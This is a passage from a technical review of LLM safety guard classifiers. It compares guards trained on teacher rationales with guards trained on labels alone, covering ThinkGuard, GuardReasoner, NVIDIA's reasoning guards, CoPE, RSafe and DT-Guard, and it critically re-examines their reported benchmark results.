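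The label-only guard started from the same Llama Guard 3 and learned from the same dataset. F1 on the four benchmarks was:

| Guard | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Further training, labels only | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| ThinkGuard | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 74.8 |

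Training on critiques adds 2.5 points on average (2.7 if one averages the four printed scores), and training on labels accounts for the other 8 points of ThinkGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3. Labels account for an even larger share of the lead on BeaverTails. ThinkGuard claims in its abstract to beat Llama Guard 3 there by about 16 points in accuracy and 27 in macro F1, which averages F1 over the categories of harm. The guard trained only on labels already had 14 of those 16 points and 26 of the 27.

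ThinkGuard's F1 is 1.4 points lower than the label-only guard's on the dataset it was trained on, although the paper's text describes it as outperforming that guard. Its F1 is 7.5 points higher on ToxicChat, 4.9 points higher on WildGuardMix, and the same on OpenAI's benchmark. A shifted cut-off between safe and unsafe doesn't explain these gains, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every cut-off, also rose by 6.2 points on ToxicChat and 4.3 on WildGuardMix.

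This is decent evidence that the guard learned something from the critiques that carries over to unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that the guard learned to read the policy better. The label-only guard may have overfitted to BeaverTails over several passes through the data, and having to write any sensible text alongside the verdict might have prevented that. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that swaps the reasons between items, which a later section covers. The comparison also uses only one score per guard, with no repeated runs.

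Wen and colleagues also trained a guard on 15,000 items to write its explanation before its verdict. Its accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 81.2% for ThinkGuard and 79.1% for labels alone, and its macro F1 was 69.3, six points below labels alone. Explanations therefore helped a little after the verdict but hurt before it, which seems to contradict GuardReasoner. The results may be compatible, because Llama Guard 3 had already been trained to answer immediately and 15,000 items may be too few to change that. Liu and colleagues used 127,000 items and models that hadn't been trained to answer immediately. Alternatively, GuardReasoner's advantage may come mostly from being compared with a weak baseline.

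ThinkGuard's accuracy rose from 69.9% with 9,000 training items to 81.2% with 15,000, a gain about five times as large as the gain from the critiques.

### Why a lead over a released guard says so little

A released guard differs from a new one in almost everything that affects its score:

| Guard | Starting model | Training data | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's own | labels | verdict, category |
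| WildGuard 7B | Mistral 7B | WildGuardTrain | labels | three verdicts |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | four public datasets | reasoning, then preferences | reasoning, three verdicts |
| ThinkGuard 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | BeaverTails, after Meta's own | labels with critiques | verdict, category, critique |

GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 probably comes mostly from its training data. Six of its 13 benchmarks are test splits of datasets it trained on. Among these, it won on prompts by 26 points on ToxicChat, 19 on Aegis and 13 on WildGuard's test. On the three prompt benchmarks from other datasets, it lost by 8 points on OpenAI Moderation and 7 on HarmBench, and tied on SimpleSafetyTests. If the lead came from reasoning, it should have carried over to these three benchmarks.

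The results for classifying responses are less clear. GuardReasoner won by 26 points on SafeRLHF, which was not in its training data. But SafeRLHF comes from largely the same researchers as BeaverTails, and the best score on it belongs to BeaverDam, a classifier from the BeaverTails project that gives no reasons. Training on that team's labels, without explanations, seems to be enough to do well on SafeRLHF.

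GuardReasoner's 21-point lead over Llama Guard 3 also partly reflects a difference in the tasks the two models perform. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a category, but it doesn't classify whether the chatbot refused. Refusal detection makes up a third of GuardReasoner's average score and accounts for more than half of its lead.

Scoring rules can add to the gap. In *ThinkGuard*, an "unsafe" verdict counts as correct only if the guard also names the right category, except for WildGuard, which has no categories. ThinkGuard was trained on BeaverTails' categories, while Llama Guard 3 was not. The two papers also report different scores for the same released guards. On ToxicChat, Wen and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 43.4, and Liu and colleagues give it 53.1. For the original Llama Guard, the figures are 26.0 and 61.6, a 36-point difference caused by how each team prompted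 the model, scored it or chose the test items.

Liu and colleagues then had three annotators relabel items that GuardReasoner got wrong, which raised its average from 84.1 to 91.0. The annotators saw the guard's reasoning as they judged its verdicts, so a persuasive explanation could have swayed them. Because the items were all GuardReasoner's errors, a new label could only raise its score, but could raise or lower a rival's. On responses, GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 grew from 16 points to 20. Liu and colleagues present the exercise as a test of explainability and concede that it is crude.

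The choice of base model and training settings affects the score even when the data and labels are the same. WildGuard and the label-only guard in the second row of the ablation were both trained on WildGuardTrain, and neither writes reasoning, but WildGuard averaged 82.0 and the other guard 78.9. That 3.1-point gap is larger than GuardReasoner's 2.1-point lead over WildGuard.

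## NVIDIA's comparison of the same guard with and without reasoning

NVIDIA ran a cleaner comparison in *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025). The paper trained two guards from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildGuardMix, the dataset that contains WildGuardTrain. One guard learned to give the labels directly, and the other learned to write a teacher's reasoning and then the labels.

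NVIDIA's label-only guard is a fair baseline, unlike GuardReasoner's, which had lost the ability to detect refusals. NVIDIA's averaged an F1 of 0.832 on standard safety benchmarks, the same as WildGuard as released, and the guard trained on reasoning scored 0.841. On custom policies, which differ from the one used in training, the label-only guard scored 0.845 and the reasoning-trained guard 0.878. This wider gap is better evidence that rationales help a guard interpret a policy, but a handful of test prompts may account for much of it.

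### DeepSeek-R1 explains the labels

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It received each conversation, a list of harm categories and the correct labels, and had to reason about why those labels apply, so every rationale is label-shown. The list for WildGuardMix consists of 13 category names, such as "Copyright Violations" and "Cyberattacks", without definitions or exceptions, so a rationale can match a request to a category but can't show how an exception works. The prompt template also has the teacher explain why the conversation falls into the harmful categories, with no separate wording for harmless conversations.

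Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 of the rationales. Common problems were repetition, explicit mentions of the correct label and far too much deliberation. To catch these, they searched for phrases that signal overthinking or give away the label, looked for repeated word sequences and had a language model judge the quality. They then regenerated the faulty rationales and checked them again, over several rounds.

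These checks mostly concern the form of a rationale. Removing "the label says harmful" makes DeepSeek-R1 seem to have worked out the answer, although it was given the answer at the start. (A later section covers the harm this can do.) A fluent, concise rationale that cites the wrong category might well pass. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse whether the rationales were correct, and their scores can show only that the rationales were useful to the student.

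### A small gain on familiar categories

These are the main results for Llama, where "standard" averages nine tests, five of prompts and four of responses:

| Guard | Standard | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Custom average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Labels alone | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
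| One-sentence reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 items | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| Full reasoning, 500 items | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.864 |

Reasoning raised average F1 on the nine standard tests by 0.009, and the whole gain came from two of them. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and from 0.879 to 0.938 on XSTest, which is designed to expose over-cautious models. On the other seven tests, the reasoning guard's F1 was 0.007 lower on average. Its largest loss was on responses from Aegis 2.0, another NVIDIA dataset, where F1 fell from 0.812 to 0.770.

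Reasoning could plausibly help on XSTest, because it contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a guard that relies on alarming words will wrongly flag them. The gain on OpenAI's benchmark is harder to interpret. ThinkGuard's critiques made no difference there and helped most on ToxicChat, where reasoning added less than a point in NVIDIA's study. If explanations taught guards a general skill, the gains in the two papers would probably appear on more of the same benchmarks.

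### Why custom policies are the harder test

A guard can score well on familiar categories without using the policy. Every WildGuardMix item comes with the same list of categories, so a student can learn what counts as harmful from the labels and ignore the list. A custom policy exposes this shortcut when it reverses a verdict. For example, if a game studio's policy allows slurs in villains' dialogue, a guard that has memorised "slurs are unsafe" will still flag the script.

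Sreedhar and colleagues used two custom-policy benchmarks, which differ in how well they test this. DynaGuardrail covers general AI safety, prompt injection, and bans on financial and tax advice. Its general safety policy overlaps with the categories in the training data. The two bans are new, but a guard can enforce them fairly well by detecting that a message is about shares or tax returns.

CoSA (Controllable Safety Alignment) comes with policies for a game developer, a public prosecutor, a book publisher, an Arabic-language course and a film producer. Some of these policies allow content that the training categories prohibit, such as graphic descriptions in legal or film work, so the guard has to set aside what it learned in training.

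Training the Llama model on WildGuardMix's labels alone raised its DynaGuardrail score from 0.746 to 0.871 but left its CoSA score almost unchanged (0.822 before training and 0.818 after). The model evidently learned a lot of what DynaGuardrail tests from these labels, but almost nothing of what CoSA tests.

Even CoSA only partly measures how well a guard uses a policy. WildGuard doesn't take a policy as input, yet it scored 0.755 on CoSA. It must have classified many of the prompts correctly by general criteria for harm, so using the policy can make a difference only within a fairly narrow range of scores.

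### Most of the gain is in CoSA

On DynaGuardrail, reasoning raised the reported average from 0.871 to 0.876, but this gain is doubtful. The label-only guard's scores on the four policies were 0.836, 0.907, 0.920 and 0.875, which average 0.885, not 0.871. The reasoning guard's four scores do average 0.876. If the individual scores are right, reasoning made the guard slightly worse on DynaGuardrail, and the overall gain on custom policies shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.8.

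On CoSA, reasoning raised F1 from 0.818 to 0.882:

| CoSA policy | Labels alone | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Game developer | 0.720 | 0.865 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.733 | 0.788 |
| Book publisher | 0.850 | 0.947 |
| Arabic-language course | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Film producer | 0.808 | 0.839 |

The largest gains are where one would hope to see them if rationales help a guard to apply an unfamiliar rule. But the test is tiny, as one can work out from the scores themselves. F1 can also be written as

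$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \text{mistakes}}$$

where $TP$ is the number of unsafe items that the guard catches, and the mistakes are its misses and false alarms together. Most of the scores that Sreedhar and colleagues report for the game developer's policy, such as 0.722, 0.765, 0.839 and 0.867, are exactly what a guard would get if it caught 13 unsafe prompts and made 10, 8, 5 or 4 mistakes. On this reading, the label-only guard made about ten mistakes and the reasoning guard about four. The biggest gain in the study would then amount to about six prompts.

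Other runs make it less likely that this was luck. Every Llama guard in the study that wrote full reasoning scored at least 0.846 on CoSA, including two trained on Aegis 2.0 and one trained on only 500 items (0.860). The comparison includes only one label-only guard, so its score of 0.818 may have been low by chance. But the untrained model scored about the same, which suggests that 0.818 wasn't unusually low.

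A more serious objection is that a guard can do better on permissive policies by becoming more lenient in general. It would then pass the villain's slurs whether or not the studio's policy allowed them. Better scores on XSTest and worse ones on Aegis responses would also fit this explanation. F1 can't show whether the guard simply became more lenient, because it combines misses and false alarms in one number. A better test would give the guard the same prompts under two policies with opposite rules and count how often its verdict changes when it should.

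### Reasoning cut to one sentence

DeepSeek-R1's rationales average 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had it shorten them to between one and ten sentences and trained a guard on each version. The guard trained on one-sentence rationales, about 15 tokens each, scored 0.841 on the standard benchmarks, the same as with full reasoning. On custom policies it scored 0.854, which is only about a quarter of the gain from full reasoning.

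Short rationales may suffice for familiar categories because there is little to explain. If a user asks how to shoplift, one sentence saying that theft is illegal is the whole argument. The book publisher's policy takes more steps to apply, and on it the guard trained on one-sentence rationales scored 0.850, the same as the guard trained on labels alone. On the public prosecutor's policy, however, it scored higher than the guard trained on full reasoning, 0.815 to 0.788, though this difference again may reflect only a few prompts.

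Shortening the rationale also gives the labels a larger share of the training signal. They make up about a twentieth of it with full reasoning and about half with a single sentence, assuming the three verdicts take about 17 tokens, as in GuardReasoner's label-only guard, and get no extra weight. This larger share may be part of the reason the shorter version does well on standard benchmarks.

The label-only guard also needs much less compute, averaging 0.019 seconds per item on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Full reasoning increased this by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and one-sentence reasoning by 34.9%, to about 0.026. The servers processed many items at once, so these averages are a better measure of the compute needed per item than of the time one user waits for a verdict.

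### A guard that can answer either way

A dual-mode guard learns to answer both with and without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues attached rationales to a random half of the training items and left the other half with labels alone. A marker at the start of the input selects the kind of answer, as with Hsieh and colleagues' two tasks.

With reasoning switched off, the dual-mode guard scored 0.847 on the standard benchmarks, 1.5 points above the guard trained on labels alone. Both guards write only verdicts, so this is some of the best evidence so far that training on rationales can help even when the guard doesn't write any as it classifies. The dual-mode guard also slightly outscored the guard that always writes its reasoning. Nearly 90% of the 1.5-point gain came from the same two tests, OpenAI's benchmark and XSTest.

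The rationales may still not have caused the improvement. The dual-mode guard practised the direct answer on only half as many items as the label-only guard, which trained for five passes over all of WildGuardMix. The label-only guard scored higher on WildGuardMix's own test prompts (0.885, compared with 0.880), as one would expect if it had fitted its training data a little too closely. A label-only guard trained on half the items might have improved on the other benchmarks too, but Sreedhar and colleagues didn't train one.

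Writing out the reasoning matters for custom policies. On CoSA, the dual-mode guard scored 0.832 with reasoning off and 0.865 with it on. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that the guard learned the familiar categories in training but has to work out how a new rule applies to each prompt, and writing helps it do that.

### How little data is enough?

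According to Sreedhar and colleagues, reasoning guards need far less training data than label-only guards. They trained reasoning guards on random subsets of WildGuardMix, four of each size. The average F1 on standard benchmarks was 0.746 with 500 items, 0.780 with 1,000, 0.828 with 2,500 and 0.840 with 5,000. The full dataset, about 17 times as large, gave no further improvement.

The study shows that a guard trained on 5,000 rationales can match or beat one trained on all the labels. But they never trained a label-only guard on any of these subsets, so we don't know whether 5,000 labels would have done worse. Llama 3.1 already scored 0.774 before any training, and it may need only a few thousand labels to learn WildGuardMix's conventions. If a label-only guard also levels off at 5,000 items, rationales don't reduce the amount of data needed.

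The main table's score of 0.828 for 500 items, close to the full dataset's 0.841, apparently comes from a guard that went through those items 50 times. Guards that went through 500 items the usual five times averaged 0.746, lower than the untrained model. Fifty passes over 500 items involve as many training steps as five passes over 5,000, so much of the difference between 0.746 and 0.828 is probably due to the amount of training and not to the data.

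The finding is useful to a team that has already decided to use rationales, whether or not they outperform labels alone, because having a 671-billion-parameter model explain 5,000 items costs about 6% of what it costs to explain all of WildGuardTrain.

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested whether extra training on the difficult items among those remaining would help. A trained guard judged each remaining item four times and was right every time on 85% of them. They counted an item as difficult if the guard was right two or three times. Adding extra copies of the difficult items to the training set and training again raised the standard average to 0.848. When they used reinforcement learning on the difficult items instead, the average fell by about a point.

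### A second model reverses the pattern

Sreedhar and colleagues trained each guard once on the complete dataset, then had it answer four times with some randomness. For the full-reasoning guard, the standard deviation over those answers was 0.002 on the standard benchmarks and 0.020 on CoSA. These figures measure how much one trained guard's answers vary, not how much the result of the main comparison would change if they trained the guards again.

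The runs on random subsets come closer, since each of those guards had different training data. At 5,000 items their standard deviation was 0.005, so a gain of 0.009 looks unremarkable. But all of these figures are for reasoning guards, and there is no spread of either kind for a label-only guard.

Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the main runs with Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, and got a different result. Reasoning raised the standard average from 0.807 to 0.830, a larger gain than for Llama. It made almost no difference on custom policies, where labels alone scored 0.831 and reasoning scored 0.834. They write that the trends persist and that reasoning helps Gemma particularly on custom policies, but in their results the gain is much larger on the standard average. One-sentence reasoning also beat full reasoning on custom policies this time, by 0.840 to 0.834.

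Gemma gained 1.9 points on CoSA but lost 1.4 on DynaGuardrail. Under the policy banning tax advice, its F1 fell from 0.874 to 0.745. The dual-mode Gemma guard also had a similar drop on that policy, from 0.874 with reasoning off to 0.729 with it on, so writing the reasoning seems to have caused the mistakes.

Sreedhar and colleagues don't explain the drop or print any of the failed answers. The guard may have learned from DeepSeek-R1's rationales to look for harm, even when applying a policy that calls for different reasoning. A question about tax deductions doesn't fit any of WildGuardMix's categories, so a guard that reasons in those terms may fail to enforce the ban. Llama shows no comparable drop, so the problem may be limited to smaller students.

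### Training on many policies at once

Adding the topic-following dataset helped Llama about as much on custom policies as many of the choices about reasoning did. The dataset contains 1,080 conversations, each with instructions about which subjects a chatbot may discuss, and a classifier has to spot the messages that go off topic. The rules vary between conversations, so a student can't do well by memorising one list.

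Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write rationales for these conversations and added them to the training data. The guard's CoSA score rose to 0.909, the highest in the study, and its custom-policy average rose to 0.893. They compare the CoSA result with a score of 0.862, a gain of 4.7 points, but that lower score matches the guard trained on 5,000 items. The gain over the full-data guard, which scored 0.882, is 2.7 points.

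NVIDIA didn't add the same conversations to the label-only guard's training. Even without rationales, the varied rules might have taught that guard to consult the policy. If so, better-chosen labels would provide part of the apparent benefit of reasoning on CoSA.

### Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B

NVIDIA released a product based on the study in November 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the guard starts from Gemma 3 4B and is trained on about 36,000 samples from a general safety dataset and the topic-following conversations. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, generated most of the rationales, which explain labels the datasets already had. NVIDIA trained the guard on one-sentence versions of these rationales to keep it fast, and gave it modes with and without reasoning.

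The model card recommends turning reasoning off for standard safety categories and on for complex or novel custom policies. The scores weakly support this advice. On standard benchmarks, the guard averages 0.848 without reasoning and 0.842 with it, so reasoning takes longer and doesn't improve the average. On custom policies, it averages 0.857 without reasoning and 0.868 with it. CoSA again accounts for most of that gain, rising from 0.846 to 0.862. The card includes no guard trained on the same data without rationales, so it shows the effect of generating reasoning at the time of use but not the effect of training on it.

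Results from a newer model cast doubt on the advice. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) adds support for images and more languages, and its rationales come from larger teachers. Its scores on the four DynaGuardrail policies average 0.878 without reasoning and 0.870 with it, and its scores on the five CoSA policies average 0.824 without and 0.828 with. Reasoning raised the score on the game developer policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it on the film producer policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

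The guard's reasoning isn't always about the policy. In a sample answer on the newer model's card, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol. The reasoning briefly covers the custom policy, which allows general health advice, but most of it is about whether to print a line for a chatbot response when there isn't one.

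## CoPE and RSafe: learning to read a policy without a teacher's rationales

Rationales improved NVIDIA's Llama guard on custom policies, but the label-only guard had trained with one unchanging list of categories, so it could learn the labels without using the list. If the correct label for a text changed with the policy, a student would need to use the policy to predict the label. Well-chosen labels might therefore teach a student to read a policy without any explanations.

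CoPE and RSafe, both from 2025, learn without a teacher's explanations. CoPE, a classifier from the company Zentropi, learns only verdicts, using training posts that appear under policies that call for different verdicts on the same post. RSafe writes out its reasoning, which it develops by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

### One post under two policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues call CoPE's method contradictory example training. Each training item consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post returns with other policies that require the opposite label. Take the earlier policy that bans slurs but lets people quote one to report abuse (policy A), and a stricter policy that bans slurs in any context (policy B). CoPE should answer 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't:

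| Post | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| "Get out of here, you X." | 1 | 1 |
| "My manager called me an X today. Where do I report him?" | 0 | 1 |
| "My manager was rude today. Where do I report him?" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a student ignores the policy and gives the second post a probability $p$ of being a violation. Its average loss over the two labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

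This is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A student can't get the loss any lower by memorising the post, but can bring it close to zero by using the policy.

The two labels also carry some of the information in a good rationale. The policies differ only in the exception for quotations, and only the label on the quoted slur changes, so the student can learn roughly what the exception covers. As with any small set of labels, though, it could learn the wrong feature, such as the absence of the word "you".

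Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each of seven harm areas, then four variations ranging from permissive to strict. For some areas they also made three to five small edits to each of these, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, which gave 15 to 25 policies per area. They reworded the major variations, but each small edit left the rest of the text unchanged. Two nearly identical policies can therefore require different labels for the same post, and the student has to detect the one definition that changed.

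A guard doesn't learn this just by having a policy in its prompt. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy, but its training covered only four kinds of harm. When Chance and Chang added an exception for reclaimed slurs to its hate-speech policy, ShieldGemma became more lenient in general, giving lower violation scores to derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones.

### Binocular labeling

CoPE's method needs correct labels for every pairing of post and policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues got most of them from SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs GPT-4 through several rounds of reasoning. They call their procedure for checking the policies and labels binocular labeling:

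1. The team writes a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewords it as heavily as it can without changing the meaning.
2. SafetyKit labels the same posts under both wordings.
3. The team reviews only the posts whose two labels differ, and keeps the label that fits the original policy better.
4. The team revises the policy to remove the ambiguities it found, and repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

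SafetyKit also writes an explanation for each label, and the team used these explanations when revising the policies. The teacher's reasoning therefore influenced CoPE through the policy text and the labels, but the student was trained only to output a single token, 0 or 1, and never on the reasoning itself.

The procedure is better at finding unclear wording than misreadings. If SafetyKit wrongly flags every quoted slur under both wordings, the labels agree and nobody reviews them. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that human readers apply consistently, but the 0.9 threshold in step 4 measures how consistently one tool applies two versions of the text.

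Such a misreading would also remove the contradiction that the training relies on. SafetyKit would label the quoted slur 1 under both policy A and policy B, and CoPE would learn that the exception makes no difference, because it can learn to apply a clause only if the labels reflect it.

The team also left out rules that require judging the author's intentions. An exception for people who quote a slur "in order to report it" might have been left out unless the policy defined it by something visible in the text, such as naming another person as the speaker. CoPE's results therefore provide little evidence about the clauses for which a written rationale might be most useful.

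### CoPE against larger models

The first CoPE model has 9 billion parameters and starts from Google's Gemma 2. Chakrabarti and colleagues ran the evaluation themselves, on posts and policy variations that they had kept out of training. They report that CoPE equals or beats frontier models across seven harm areas, but their result tables cover only five. The model card for its successor, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, published in May 2026, has results for all seven from a new test, which Zentropi also ran. F1 for the original CoPE and its OpenAI competitors was:

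| Harm area | CoPE, 2025 test | GPT-4o, 2025 test | CoPE, 2026 test | GPT-5.4, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Drugs | not given | not given | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Violence | not given | not given | 0.76 | 0.66 |

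These are impressive scores for a model of this size that answers with one token. In 2026 it averaged 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4, which reasons before answering.

CoPE's lead over GPT-5.4 depends on toxicity, however. On the other six areas, GPT-5.4 averages 0.81 and CoPE 0.80. The toxicity scores are consistent with a test containing only 33 toxic posts, in which GPT-5.4 caught all 33 but wrongly flagged about 47 harmless posts, while CoPE caught 30 and wrongly flagged 15. The 2025 paper defines toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation, and GPT-5.4 may have applied a broader definition.

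That could mean CoPE is better at following an unusual definition, or that it had already learned what Zentropi usually means by the word from training on the company's other toxicity policies. The 2025 test is ambiguous in the same way, because its policies were variations on the ones used in training.

CoPE's advantage also shrinks on outside data. On ETHOS, a public hate-speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83 and ShieldGemma 0.82. On Zentropi's own hate-speech test that year, Llama Guard 3 had trailed CoPE by 17 points and ShieldGemma by 11. Reading the policy may matter less on ETHOS because its labels follow a conventional idea of hate speech, or CoPE may have learned Zentropi's way of labelling.

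The successor allows a better comparison because the card also lists the model it started from, a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active at a time. Zentropi's training raised average F1 from 0.76 to 0.81. Scores rose 15 points on toxicity and 12 on violence, but fell 5 on drugs and 6 on sexual content. Training on labels evidently helped overall, but this doesn't show that the contradictions were responsible. Zentropi would need to train another student on the same number of labels, with no post recurring under conflicting policies, and neither the paper nor the card reports one.

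F1 also measures policy reading only indirectly. Zentropi's data could be used to count directly how often verdicts change with the policy, and the company says it will publish a steerability benchmark separately. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, wrote in May 2026 that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks and that custom policies make the problem harder.

### RSafe learns from a reward

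CoPE uses no reasoning, whereas in *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason without a teacher. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and used about 10,000 labelled examples from public datasets. The prompt lists 18 categories of harm and instructs the model to reason step by step before answering "safe" or "unsafe". They did not first train the model to copy worked examples.

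For each item the model writes several answers, each with its own reasoning. The reward for answer $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \alpha\,\text{fmt}_i + (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}_i$$

where $\text{fmt}_i$ is 1 if the answer follows the required format, $\text{acc}_i$ is 1 if it follows the format and the verdict matches the label, and $\alpha$ sets how much the format counts. Training then compares each reward with the average for that item:

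$$A_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of answers. A positive $A_i$ makes the whole answer, including its reasoning, more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the model writes three answers: one correct, one wrong but in the right format, and one in the wrong format. Their rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.37, and the values of $A_i$ are about 0.63, −0.27 and −0.37. If all three are correct, every $A_i$ is zero and the item gives no training signal about the verdict.

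Like the label checks of 2023, the reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a bad reason that leads to a correct verdict becomes more likely. RSafe can't learn such a reason from a teacher's rationales, but it can reinforce one that Qwen already tends to give, such as "contains a slur". Correctly labelled examples of quoted slurs would penalise this reason if the training set contained enough of them. Zheng and colleagues note that the starting model's reasoning ability limits what RSafe can learn.

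In the RSafe paper's tests on six benchmarks, RSafe and GuardReasoner 8B both average an F1 of 0.82, while WildGuard, which writes no reasoning, averages 0.80. GuardReasoner learned from about 127,000 of GPT-4o's rationales, so RSafe's matching score suggests that a guard can learn to reason usefully about safety without a teacher's explanations. However, the two guards also differ in starting model and data.

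In Zheng and colleagues' tests, RSafe averaged 0.70 without its reinforcement learning and 0.71 without its reasoning, and they conclude that both parts are indispensable. But the version without reasoning is a doubtful baseline. It scored 0.720 on BeaverTails, barely above the 0.717 of the version without reinforcement learning. In the ThinkGuard experiment, training on BeaverTails' labels alone raised a guard's F1 on that benchmark by 19 points. A properly trained label-only version of RSafe would probably have come much closer to the full one.

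### New categories without new training

Zheng and colleagues tested whether RSafe could apply categories it hadn't trained on, using WildGuardTest, a dataset not used in its training. With its usual 18 categories, RSafe had an F1 of 0.772, the same as Llama Guard. When they put WildGuardTest's own categories in the prompt, RSafe's F1 rose to 0.823 with no further training.

Part of the gain came from flagging more prompts. The published scores imply that for every 1,000 ordinary prompts, RSafe caught about 44 more harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4 or 5 more harmless ones, which is a real improvement. For every 1,000 adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, it caught about 42 more harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 30 more harmless ones.

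The test is also easier than the custom policies in NVIDIA's study, because WildGuardTest's categories change which harms the guard should look for but don't require it to permit anything it learned to prohibit. Zheng and colleagues also didn't give the new categories to the version without reasoning, so something other than its reasoning may have helped RSafe adapt.

OpenAI has used a similar reward on a larger scale. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI trained an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts on policy labelling tasks. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, are an open version of this approach and reason from whatever policy a developer supplies. However, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform them, and it suggests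 a dedicated classifier where more complex risks require higher accuracy. Such a classifier needs retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) also warns that the models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison that adds rationales to CoPE's training data and keeps everything else the same. Chakrabarti and colleagues left explanations to future work and saw them mainly as a way to help moderators and users understand decisions. CoPE's 2026 successor still outputs one token.

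SafetyKit wrote an explanation for every label, so much of the material for the experiment already exists. The team would have to replace the explanations written for labels that it later corrected, and give both students the same number of passes over the labels. It could then compare how often each student changes its verdict when a policy clause changes.

If rationales help mainly by making a student use the policy, they should add little here, because the conflicting labels already do that. If they help by identifying the relevant feature of the post, a student trained on rationales should still do better, especially on clauses with few examples. A quotation exception that affects only ten training posts would be a good test case.

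## DT-Guard: rationales in training, labels only in use

DT-Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group, trains on a teacher's written reasoning, but in use it outputs only three short labels: the intent, the category of risk and the verdict. It falls between CoPE, which learns from verdicts alone, and RSafe, which writes out its reasoning for every item it judges. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, without the reasoning. Their results therefore help test a 2023 claim by Ma and colleagues that reasoning in the training data helps even a model that writes none. Ma and colleagues had no sound label-only student for comparison.

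### Between a bare label and a paragraph

The intent and category labels give more detail than a bare verdict but, unlike a prose rationale, add only a few tokens. The student generates them before the verdict, so they can influence it, as a rationale can in the rationale-first format. They are also much easier to check against human annotations than a paragraph of reasoning, because a team can count the matches.

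But they carry little information. DT-Guard has nine risk categories, so naming one adds at most 3.2 bits to the verdict "unsafe". The intent label adds even less. "Normal" covers benign requests and safe responses, "risky" covers unsafe content with no attack technique, and "attack" covers unsafe prompts that try to trick the model into breaking its rules, so the intent nearly determines the verdict. Beyond that, the label mainly shows whether an unsafe prompt uses an attack, and only 1.35% of the training items are labeled "attack". When someone quotes a slur to report it, "normal" repeats that the post is safe but doesn't identify the quotation as the reason.

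### What happens to a disputed verdict

Liu and colleagues collected about 1.9 million labelled prompts and responses from existing safety datasets. GLM-5.1, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote reasoning for each item, followed by an intent, a category and a verdict of "safe", "unsafe" or "borderline". It seems to have worked answer-blind, because the next steps compare its verdict with the original label:

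1. If the two match, the item stays, with everything GLM-5.1 wrote about it.
2. If they differ, GLM-5.1 judges the item three more times.
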